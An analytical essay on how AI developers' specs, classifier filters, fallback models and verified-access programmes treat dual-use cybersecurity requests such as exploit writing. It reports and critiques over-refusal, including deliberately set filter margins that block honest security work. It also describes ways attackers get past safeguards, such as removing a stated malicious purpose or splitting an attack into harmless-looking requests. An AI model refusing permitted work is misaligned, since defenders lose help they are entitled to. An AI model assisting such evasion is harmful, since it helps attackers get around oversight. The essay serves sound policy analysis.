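These rules are hard to apply to exploits. The Spec tells models to assume good intentions only when no other rule forbids the answer, so whether a model should write an exploit depends on whether the exploit counts as actionable steps towards harm. An exploit written for a practice server arguably doesn't count, but the same code might work on a stranger's server.

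The Spec treats unnecessary refusal as an error too. If a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should refuse to help with the forgery but explain how to pursue the claim properly. A model that won't write an exploit could give a safe completion by explaining the flaw and helping to repair it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't leave every decision about which instructions to obey to the model's own sense of right and wrong. If it trained models to obey only the instructions they considered good for society, OpenAI would be making very broad moral judgments on everyone's behalf.

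The Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) treats models' adherence to such documents as a separate question that researchers need to measure. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities. It doesn't mention dual-use code, but it also refers to small changes it doesn't list.

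### Claims that a model can't check

In the Spec's examples, how much weight the model should give an unverified claim depends on the topic. If a user claims to run a shop and asks about common shoplifting methods, the model should list the methods without giving detailed instructions. OpenAI accepts that a thief could misuse the list, but treats this as misuse by the user, which it can punish by taking action against the account.

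In another example, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give general arguments, not ones tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get targeted political messages by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

The difference makes sense if a false claim matters more when it gets someone something valuable. An attacker could gain a lot from a working exploit, much more than a thief gains from a list of familiar shoplifting methods. So the political example is probably the better guide to how a model should treat someone who claims to be a penetration tester.

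The Spec also prohibits agents from hacking "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". A user's instruction can count as applicable if it doesn't conflict with a higher rule. But an intruder can write the same authorisation as a tester, and the rule includes no method for checking who owns the target. The ban on illicit behavior would stop an intruder who admitted the purpose but might not stop one who hid it.

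Defenders often already have the dangerous code and need help understanding it. The Spec lets models translate, summarise or classify restricted material that a user supplies, because this adds little to what the user already has. Models still mustn't fill in missing parts or fix errors in instructions meant to cause harm. Hugging Face's request to analyse an intruder's commands would seem to fit this exception, but a request to repair a broken exploit would not.

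This exception also makes some benchmark results harder to interpret. RMCBench counts translating malicious code into another programming language as harmful compliance. A developer following the Spec might let its model do some of those translations but have it refuse to fill in missing malicious code.

### Usage policies and different versions of one model

Developers also write rules for users. In its usage policies, OpenAI says it assumes the best of users but holds them accountable for misuse, and that they may lose access if they break the rules. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, interprets the policies as separating authorised security work from compromising systems without authorisation.

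That distinction is easier to apply to an account than to a single message, because investigators can look at what a user did over several weeks, whereas a model may see only a request for a scanner. OpenAI similarly notes in the Spec that some violations are hard to prevent through model behavior because they depend on what someone does with the answer.

Anthropic's constitution rejects a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach, so uncertainty about who owns a codebase wouldn't by itself justify refusing to check it for vulnerabilities. But the limits also depend on the product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a page in its Korean documentation, states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model. Fable has additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities, while Mythos, which lacks them, is available only to approved organisations. Fable may therefore refuse because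 of Anthropic's rules for the general public, even if Anthropic considers the same help acceptable for an approved security team.

The EU's voluntary code of practice may make these policies more explicit. According to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, the EU asks signatories of the code to describe how they intend their most capable models to operate, including the topics on which the models should refuse instructions. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A list of topics might not settle the hardest cases, since cybersecurity covers both checking code for flaws and exploiting them.

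### The codebase requests under these policies

Linder and colleagues' four requests about a private codebase show where the Spec's general rules are clear. The table gives their ratings of how much each answer would contribute to an attack, and the response the rules seem to favour. OpenAI doesn't discuss these four requests in the rules, so those responses are inferences.

| Request | Contribution to an attack | Likely response under the Model Spec |
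|---|---|---|
| Check for syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none | Help fully |
| Check for common web vulnerabilities | Minimal | Help fully, assuming good faith |
| Also write exploits for any flaws found | Meaningful | Explain and help repair the flaws; unclear whether to supply the exploits |
| Also find targets online and attack them | Full or nearly full | Refuse |

The presumption of good faith matters most for the vulnerability check, and Anthropic's view that a model shouldn't refuse whenever it is in doubt also favours helping with it. That presumption can't justify helping with the final request, because a user is very unlikely to have permission to attack whatever systems a search engine finds.

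The exploit request remains difficult. A model could reasonably demonstrate the crash and fix the bug but withhold the exploit. That would be over-refusal if the user were an authorised tester who had to prove that an outsider could take over the server. Another model might supply the exploit because the user wrote "private codebase", even though the user could have stolen the code.

### Irregular's five dimensions

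Linder and colleagues argue that developers need more than a list of forbidden topics. They rate each request on five dimensions, assuming the model complies fully and correctly.

| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | The likely harm if the user is an attacker | Limited and reversible to possible loss of life |
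| Technical complexity | The security expertise in the answer | None to more than ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to protection against wide classes of attack |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make the request | Almost never to routinely |

Security experts developed the dimensions by writing benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rating them without considering the stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. When they found one, they refined the categories or added a dimension.

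Technical complexity can count for or against helping. An answer that contains expert knowledge may let an attacker do something they couldn't do before, but it may also help a small company that can't afford an expert. A simple answer makes less difference to either of them because they could probably find it with a web search.

The framework combines contribution and complexity to estimate how much an answer raises the chance of a successful attack. The offensive value of an answer is then roughly

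$$U = \Delta P \times H$$

where ΔP is the increase in the chance of success and H is the harm. One answer may help with several attacks, so a developer can average these values or use the worst one. Suppose an answer raises the chance of a minor attack by 10 percentage points, with harm of 10, and the chance of a serious attack by 1 point, with harm of 1,000. The values are 1 and 10, so the average is 5.5. A developer who refuses anything above 8 would help when using the average but refuse when using the worst case.

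The dimensions can be more useful than a catalogue of attack techniques, as two requests about making software start automatically show. One concerns Windows, where administrators often set programs to start when someone logs in. The other concerns a Cisco Meraki network device, where this is less common and harder to detect. MITRE ATT&CK puts both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and rarer among honest users.

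However, they treat the Windows request inconsistently. They describe it as having meaningful defensive relevance but rate its defensive benefit as negligible. Under their most restrictive sample policy, which allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate benefit, a model would refuse this common administrative task.

The sample policies can also produce other kinds of over-refusal. One request asks the model to review a company's DNS settings, which direct internet traffic to its systems, and suggest more secure ones. The experts judged that answering would contribute almost nothing to an attack and would significantly benefit defense. The restrictive policy still rejects the request because it allows only low-risk requests, and the experts rated this one's offensive risk as medium. The two more permissive policies allow it.

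Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three policies and warn that the restrictive one would block useful work. Their table also lists one low-risk request with moderate benefit as refused under the restrictive policy, although that policy's stated rule would allow the request. A developer would need to resolve such discrepancies before turning the policy into training data.

So far, the framework is a way to organise expert judgment. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed about the skill a task required. To find out whether the resulting policy reduces both errors, a developer would need to automate the ratings and test the policy on new requests. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the company's summary of the paper, also lists automatic rating as a requirement for practical use.

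### Two requests for the same actions

The framework's main example is a pair of requests that ask the model to use cloud login details to find files that may contain passwords, copy them and delete recent activity logs. Only one opens by stating a malicious purpose. Linder and colleagues report that three frontier models, which they don't name, refused that request and complied with the other.

The experts rated the shared actions as a meaningful contribution to an attack with moderate risk. They considered the defensive benefit limited and thought honest users would rarely make the request. An audit or incident investigation might occasionally involve some of these steps, but deleting the logs would remove evidence that investigators need. A cautious developer could therefore treat complying with the neutral version as the mistake and refusing the other version as correct.

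The experiment supports the argument that developers should judge requests by their content. An attacker can remove the malicious opening and still get the same help, so a model that relies on that opening will catch only careless attackers. Ignoring the opening would also make decisions more consistent and easier to audit, because reviewers could compare the requested actions without guessing each user's intent.

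Another example suggests that models may react too strongly to alarming words. The same three models refused a request to collect data from websites that try to prevent automated access, but complied with the neutrally worded request to copy files that might contain passwords and to delete logs. The first request may have deserved a refusal, but the second posed a clearer threat to someone's systems. These few selected examples can't show how often models make this kind of mistake.

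The Model Spec, by contrast, tells models to refuse a user who reveals illicit intent, even when they would give someone else the same information. Since honest users rarely confess to an attack, a developer could combine the two approaches by counting an admission of bad intent against the user while giving little weight to a claim of good intent. The model would still have to judge the content of the neutral version carefully.

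### Authorisation still matters

The strongest reason to look beyond content is that much security work is legitimate only with permission. A penetration tester and an intruder may run the same exploit against the same server, but only the tester has the owner's permission. A model following a policy based entirely on content must treat both users alike.

Linder and colleagues keep some of this context in their ratings. They say the credential request has limited defensive benefit "without additional context", which suggests that the right context could increase that benefit. They also use the frequency of honest requests as a weak sign of intent. A rare request can still be legitimate, for example if it is for a task that a company performs only once a year.

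Their answer is to verify users and give trusted professionals more access. A claim of permission in the request is still not enough, but permission can count once someone has checked it. However, checking a person's job doesn't establish permission for every target. A qualified tester could have a contract to attack one company's systems and no right to attack another's.

Irregular's earlier article, *Navigating Dual-Use*, gave user history a larger role. It suggested that a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques might deserve more scrutiny than someone with a long record of defensive research. It also said that, besides simply allowing or refusing a request, a provider can allow it but monitor the user, require verification first, or refuse it and continue monitoring.

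A user's history can help explain an unusual request that fits their established work. Relying on history can also disadvantage honest newcomers, such as a student or a company facing its first attack. An experienced attacker may have a genuine record of security research, as some of Anthropic's misuse cases show. Past behavior is harder to fake than a job title, but it doesn't establish the purpose of the next request.

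The article also suggests that a provider might refuse to write an exploit for a newly published flaw but allow one for an older flaw that most organisations should have repaired. Refusing at first could reduce harm while many systems are exposed, but it could also block defenders when they most need to test their own systems.

### Harmful work split into small requests

Judging each request by its content works poorly when an attacker divides the work into harmless-looking parts. Irregular points out that someone who wants a port scanner, which finds the network services a computer exposes, could ask separately for code that connects to one port and a script that counts through a range of numbers. Both are ordinary programming tasks, and the user can combine the two pieces of code without further help.

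This scanner is easy to get elsewhere, so refusing either part would accomplish little. The problem is more serious when the pieces form an attack the user couldn't otherwise carry out. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, the spying operation that used Claude Code, as an example of why checking requests individually isn't enough. Individual requests in such an operation may contribute little even when their combined effect is large.

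A developer can look at the whole conversation, a user's activity across conversations, or the sequence of actions an agent has taken. This added context may reveal that a network scan, a stolen password and a request to copy files belong to one intrusion. It can also lead to more over-refusal, because a legitimate incident investigation can involve the same systems, credentials and files.

Wider monitoring also has limits. An attacker can use several accounts or combine code from different companies' models. A provider can link some of this activity but won't see requests sent to a model running on the attacker's own computer. Linder and colleagues therefore describe their prompt-level framework as necessary but insufficient, and leave the rules for combining requests to future work.

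They also propose distinguishing between writing code and running it, which the current dimensions don't do. A developer could then let a model explain or draft an exploit for an approved tester but require a person to run it against a server. This would give the tester a chance to check the target, though it wouldn't stop an attacker from running the code.

### OpenAI's test of exploit requests

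*GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published for two versions of GPT-5.6 on an internal benchmark. The requests involved exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws), authentication bypass and privilege escalation (gaining more rights than an account should have). The standard version, with its guardrails on, completed 1.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

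GPT-5.6-Cyber is based on GPT-5.6 Sol and available only to vetted security professionals. OpenAI trained it to find unknown flaws and build exploit chains, and to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. The result shows that a developer can choose to make a model much more willing to help with such work, but not how much of the difference came from the new training.

Filters may account for much of the standard GPT-5.6 Sol product's low score on OpenAI's benchmark, since all of Sol's refusals in CyberDualEval came from provider filters. OpenAI's benchmark has different requests, so the same may not hold there. To isolate the effect of training, OpenAI could run the original Sol on its benchmark without filters. If Sol then completed most of the requests, the standard product's low score would mainly reflect its filters.

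Help Net Security describes the benchmark as measuring how often each model agrees to handle a request. A high score for "completed" requests may therefore mean only that the model supplied answers, whether or not the exploits worked. Tests that run the code are needed to measure how useful the answers were to the professional or how dangerous they were.

It is hard to call either score good without knowing who would send the requests. The standard product failed to complete 98.5% of legitimate work if they all came from authorised researchers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with 95% of attacks if they all came from intruders. Both policies could be sensible if vetting kept nearly all malicious users out of the specialised product. By the earlier arithmetic, a large enough fall in the share of attackers can change the right response to the same request.

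The comparison covers only requests for advanced offensive work. It leaves out ordinary defensive requests, such as checking a codebase for flaws, and requests that even a vetted professional shouldn't get help with. A model could therefore outscore GPT-5.6-Cyber by agreeing to everything, and the standard product's score is close to what a model would get by refusing everything.

OpenAI also chose the requests and graded the answers, and outsiders can't inspect the internal test set. The company had a commercial reason to show security professionals that its specialised model would refuse less. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about how often professionals will get help with their own work, though a gap of 93.5 percentage points is still plausible, especially since OpenAI designed the two products to behave differently.

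Anthropic's figure for Fable's new classifier likewise covers only one of the two errors, and OpenAI's safe-completion experiment gave no separate results for code. These figures measure different things, so they can't support a ranking of the two companies' models.

These results don't show a trend over time either. Five of the closed models in CyberDualEval refused a much larger share of safe requests in 2026 than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did in Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests. The newer products may be stricter, but the difference could also come from the later test, which asked agents to demonstrate real flaws and included provider filters. Developers could separate these explanations by running old and new models on one fixed set of requests, with and without filters, and publishing both error rates.

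OpenAI's product decisions also depend on what a model can do. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* discusses safeguards for models that could create working exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or substantially help with stealthy intrusions. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the company's framework for judging dangerous capabilities doesn't determine who should get access. OpenAI could therefore delay its more capable Astra model and release GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users three days later without contradicting that framework.

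## Filters, fallback models and verified access

A company can make a product stricter or looser without retraining the model by changing the filter around it or exempting some customers from the filter. Anthropic does both with the model behind the filtered Fable and the restricted Mythos, as described most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In CyberDualEval, filters and fallbacks produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so such settings may matter more to people who use these products than the model's own training.

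### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the process for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

1. The user sends a message. The filter's classifiers check the message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory.
2. If the classifiers flag nothing, Fable answers. They can still stop an answer partway through if it starts to look harmful.
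3. If they flag offensive cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 receives the request instead. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered.
4. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.
5. Opus has its own filter. If that also blocks the request, the user can reword it or apply for verified access.

Users can turn off automatic switching to the fallback model, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns a stop code and no answer.

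The classifiers check everything the model reads, so they can block an honest request because of text that someone else wrote. For example, they could block an incident responder who uploads an intruder's commands, which may be what happened to Hugging Face.

Anthropic calls a fallback to Opus a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is probably true for a routine code review, but less so for a proof of concept, since Opus 4.8's own filter stopped about 82% of those requests in CyberDualEval. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher quoted in Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*, also found that Fable 5 handed every turn of authorised, multi-step exploitation work to Opus 4.8.

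Fallbacks also make it harder to evaluate a product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score would have measured the older model.

Anthropic's newer Opus models have a lighter version of the same system. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a narrow set of risky requests either goes to a weaker model or gets no answer. Cyber Security News reports that, by default, Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code but will not scan compiled programs, run penetration tests or generate exploits.

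### Where Anthropic sets the line

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, log tampering, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known users |
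| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The third row is an example of deliberate over-refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find it frustrating. A benchmark would count these blocks as errors, even though the filter is working as Anthropic intended.

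The distinction between the two dual-use categories is hard to apply to vulnerability checks because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, which nobody knows until a model has checked the code. The owner of a codebase who asks for a security check therefore can't tell in advance which category the request belongs to, and a filter that processes only the request can't determine this either.

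### Why most blocked users may be honest

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 100,000 security requests, 0.5% of them malicious, and that its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The filter then stops 475 of the 500 malicious requests and 4,975 of the 99,500 honest ones, so only 8.7% of the requests it stops are malicious.

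That share follows from Bayes' rule, as with claimed professions. The table shows how it changes under different invented assumptions.

| Malicious share | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Malicious stopped | Honest stopped | Malicious share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 475 | 4,975 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 1% | 475 | 995 | 32.3% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 15% | 495 | 14,925 | 3.2% |
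| 5% | 95% | 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50.0% |

The third row shows the filter with a larger safety margin. It stops 20 more malicious requests than in the first row, but also 9,950 more honest ones, about 500 for each malicious one. With the earlier illustrative values, where helping an honest user has a value of 1 and helping a malicious one has a value of −500, the benefit of the stricter setting barely outweighs the harm. If attackers could easily get nine tenths of the harmful help elsewhere, the stricter setting would clearly be a mistake.

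A fallback changes the calculation only if the weaker model helps honest users more than it helps attackers. If Opus gives honest users 80% of what Fable would have given them, but gives attackers only 20%, the 9,950 extra honest blocks reduce benefit by 1,990 units, while the 20 extra malicious ones prevent 8,000 units of harm. If Opus gave both groups 80%, the lost benefit and prevented harm would be nearly equal again.

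Long tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm because the filter runs more checks. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of honest requests and the checks were independent, 20 checks per session would interrupt an agent in 18% of honest sessions. Real checks in one session are probably not independent, but the per-request rate still understates how often an agent's user will see a block.

### The rates that Anthropic has published

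When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average covers all users and topics, so it doesn't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless, and it gives little information about the effect on security professionals. The security firm CovertSwarm objects in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job". The figure is consistent with this objection, since a filter could interrupt every security session and still trigger in fewer than 5% of all sessions if security work made up less than 5% of use.

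The launch post also gives some evidence about how much the filter catches. An external partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection, and it complied with none of them. This doesn't show whether the filter lets legitimate security questions through, since a filter that blocked all security questions would get the same result.

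Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but only in biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) and AI development. It says its false positive rates are lowest in those areas, so its cybersecurity filter must have had a higher rate as of September 2026, though its billing rules don't give the figure.

### Adjustments since June

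Fable 5's filter became stricter within three weeks of launch. On 12 June, Amazon's findings led to export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Before restoring the model, Anthropic added a classifier that it acknowledged would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic, the output that caused the dispute gave attackers almost nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report included a demonstration of how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. If it is right, the company accepted more over-refusal to prevent something that was barely over-compliance, and it did so to get its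 product back on the market. The earlier formula for when to comply does not account for government orders.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter so that it would flag fewer harmless requests. In November, it released Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

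A 60% fall in blocks would be a large improvement if the filter still caught the same attackers. In the first illustrative example, total blocks would drop from 5,450 to 2,180. If those still included all 475 malicious requests, the filter would wrongly flag 1.7% of honest requests instead of 5%. However, Anthropic counted all blocks without separating out the mistaken ones. Some of the fall could come from a change in what users asked, unless the two versions received similar requests.

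### Anthropic's verification programme

A user whose work the filter blocks can ask Anthropic to loosen it. Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme for this had one access tier and covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. The current version, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three tiers and includes Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
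|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

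People who only review code, patch known problems or sort security alerts don't need the programme. The Defense tier includes malware analysis and incident response, both of which Anthropic had classed as benign for Fable 5 in July. Professionals may therefore need verification to avoid false alarms as well as to get help that Anthropic considers risky.

Individuals prove their identity with government identification and sometimes a live photograph. For the Red Team tier, an established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one must show a year of business registration, at least two certified testers and recent client work, among other things. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

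Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, even for verified users, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, as well as independent bug hunting for companies that pay for reports. A penetration-testing firm needs a second approval before it can use the model for clients. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the client may see only the finished, reviewed report.

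Anthropic monitors approved users by keeping their data and having people review requests that its automated systems flag. The standard retention period for all use of Fable and Mythos is 30 days, but some organisations are exempt and can join the programme without Anthropic storing their data. Participants must also meet security requirements such as multi-factor authentication, because an intruder who took over a verified account would gain its privileges.

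### Finished results instead of access

Anthropic offers another route for defenders who don't need direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful work. A tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a patch or an alert carries much less risk. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, works this way and is available to business customers who haven't joined the verification programme.

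This approach directly limits surplus operational code, because a maintainer who gets only a list of flaws and suggested fixes can't accidentally receive a working exploit. But a tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable won't get the proof either. A list of flaws is also still useful to someone who scans a stolen codebase.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added higher tiers for customers who do more to prove they are defenders. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned defensive work, and it also considers how much they could strengthen security more widely. That last criterion favours large companies and well-known researchers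 over someone who protects a single small business.

One of the benefits was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with looser limits on security work. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that it could also examine compiled programs for malware and vulnerabilities without their source code. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI gave the model to government AI institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

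Anthropic loosens restrictions by removing some of the filters from a model that the public also uses. OpenAI has also trained separate models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users, so part of the difference between its public and restricted products comes from training. GPT-6 Astra's results in CyberDualEval showed that the public product can be very strict.

OpenAI also needs to see what approved users do. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* says the company may restrict some capabilities for customers whose data it doesn't retain. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for businesses, OpenAI says it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially when combined with its other safeguards.

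### What a check can establish

The best argument for verification is that someone checks a claim that anyone could otherwise type. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the rules that require banks to identify customers before opening an account.

In the same illustrative set of 100,000 requests, if 60% of honest users and 1% of attackers could pass a check, as assumed before, verified users would send 59,700 honest requests and 5 malicious ones. The ordinary filter would block 2,985 of the honest requests to stop about 5 malicious ones, so there is a good case for loosening it for these users. The case is weaker if the few attackers who can pass a check are also the most skilled, because each of them could do far more harm than average.

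By the same arithmetic, people who remain unverified would be at a disadvantage. They would send 39,800 honest requests and 495 malicious ones, so the malicious share of their requests would rise from 0.5% to 1.2%. A company that set its filter by that share would have a reason to make it stricter for all unverified users, most of whom are honest.

A verified job doesn't prove permission for every target, so Anthropic also asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This still relies on the applicant's word, but a known organisation that breaks it could lose its access, so it has much more to lose by lying than an anonymous user does.

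### Delay, exclusion and inconsistent results

Even a two-day wait for approval is too long for a company that has just discovered an intruder. Anthropic partly addresses this by not requiring approval for ordinary defensive work and by giving applicants for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. A security team can also apply before an emergency. Organisations that use Mythos through a cloud provider may have to wait about five more business days after approval.

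Independent researchers can never get more than Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals. They can ask for help validating a vulnerability, but exploit development requires the Red Team tier. Even experts disagree about where validation ends and exploit development begins, so independent researchers may find it hard to predict which requests Defense Access will allow.

Some organisations may also fail to qualify because of where they operate or whom they serve. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but they are separate from whether a particular request is honest.

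Access has also depended on which product a developer uses. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software who used Opus 4.8 through the coding tool Cursor complained that most prompts were blocked and that there was no way to apply for verified access. Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to business teams first. Since October, Anthropic has allowed other companies' platforms to offer its two lower tiers.

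Approval doesn't guarantee consistent help either. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It offered an appeal form for both problems. The current programme carries a similar warning about blocked work, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

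Companies can also reach different decisions about the same person. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports getting Anthropic's approval instantly but failing to join OpenAI's programme, even though the identity check succeeded. OpenAI's support staff reportedly couldn't escalate the case, and the researcher suspected a software bug. This is a single forum post, so it's unclear how often this happens.

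### When users leave for open-weight models

People who can't get verified, or don't want to, can run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. The provider then can't monitor the work, whether the user is a defender or an attacker.

Anthropic's rules partly account for the spread of open-weight models. The company treats finding a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models would miss it, so as open-weight models improve, more vulnerability checks should count as low-risk. The rule for exploits has no such condition, so unless Anthropic changes it, users without verified access will still be unable to get an exploit from Fable, even one that a free model could write.
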